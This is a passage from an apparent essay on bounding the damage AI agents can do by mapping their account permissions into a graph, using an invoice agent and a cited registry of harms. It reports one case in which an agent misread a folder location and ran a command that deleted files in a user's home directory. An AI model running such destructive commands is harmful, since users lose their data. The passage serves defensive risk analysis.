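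The lines in the graph have to be specific enough for this to work. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes an agent that got the location of a folder wrong and ran a command that deleted files in the user's home directory. The graph would need to continue from that agent's "shell" to every file the user's account can delete, because a line that stopped at "shell" would not show what was at risk.

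For the invoice agent, the graph gives an upper limit on direct damage. If the administrator's account can change 4,000 suppliers' records and the clerk's can change 150, switching the agent to the clerk's account cuts by 96% the number of records it could ruin, however badly the model behaves. The limit doesn't cover what people do with the agent's answers. If the agent wrongly reports that an invoice matches its purchase order, the clerk may pay it from her own account. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, people acted on an AI system's output in 36 cases, and 31 of those ended in real harm.
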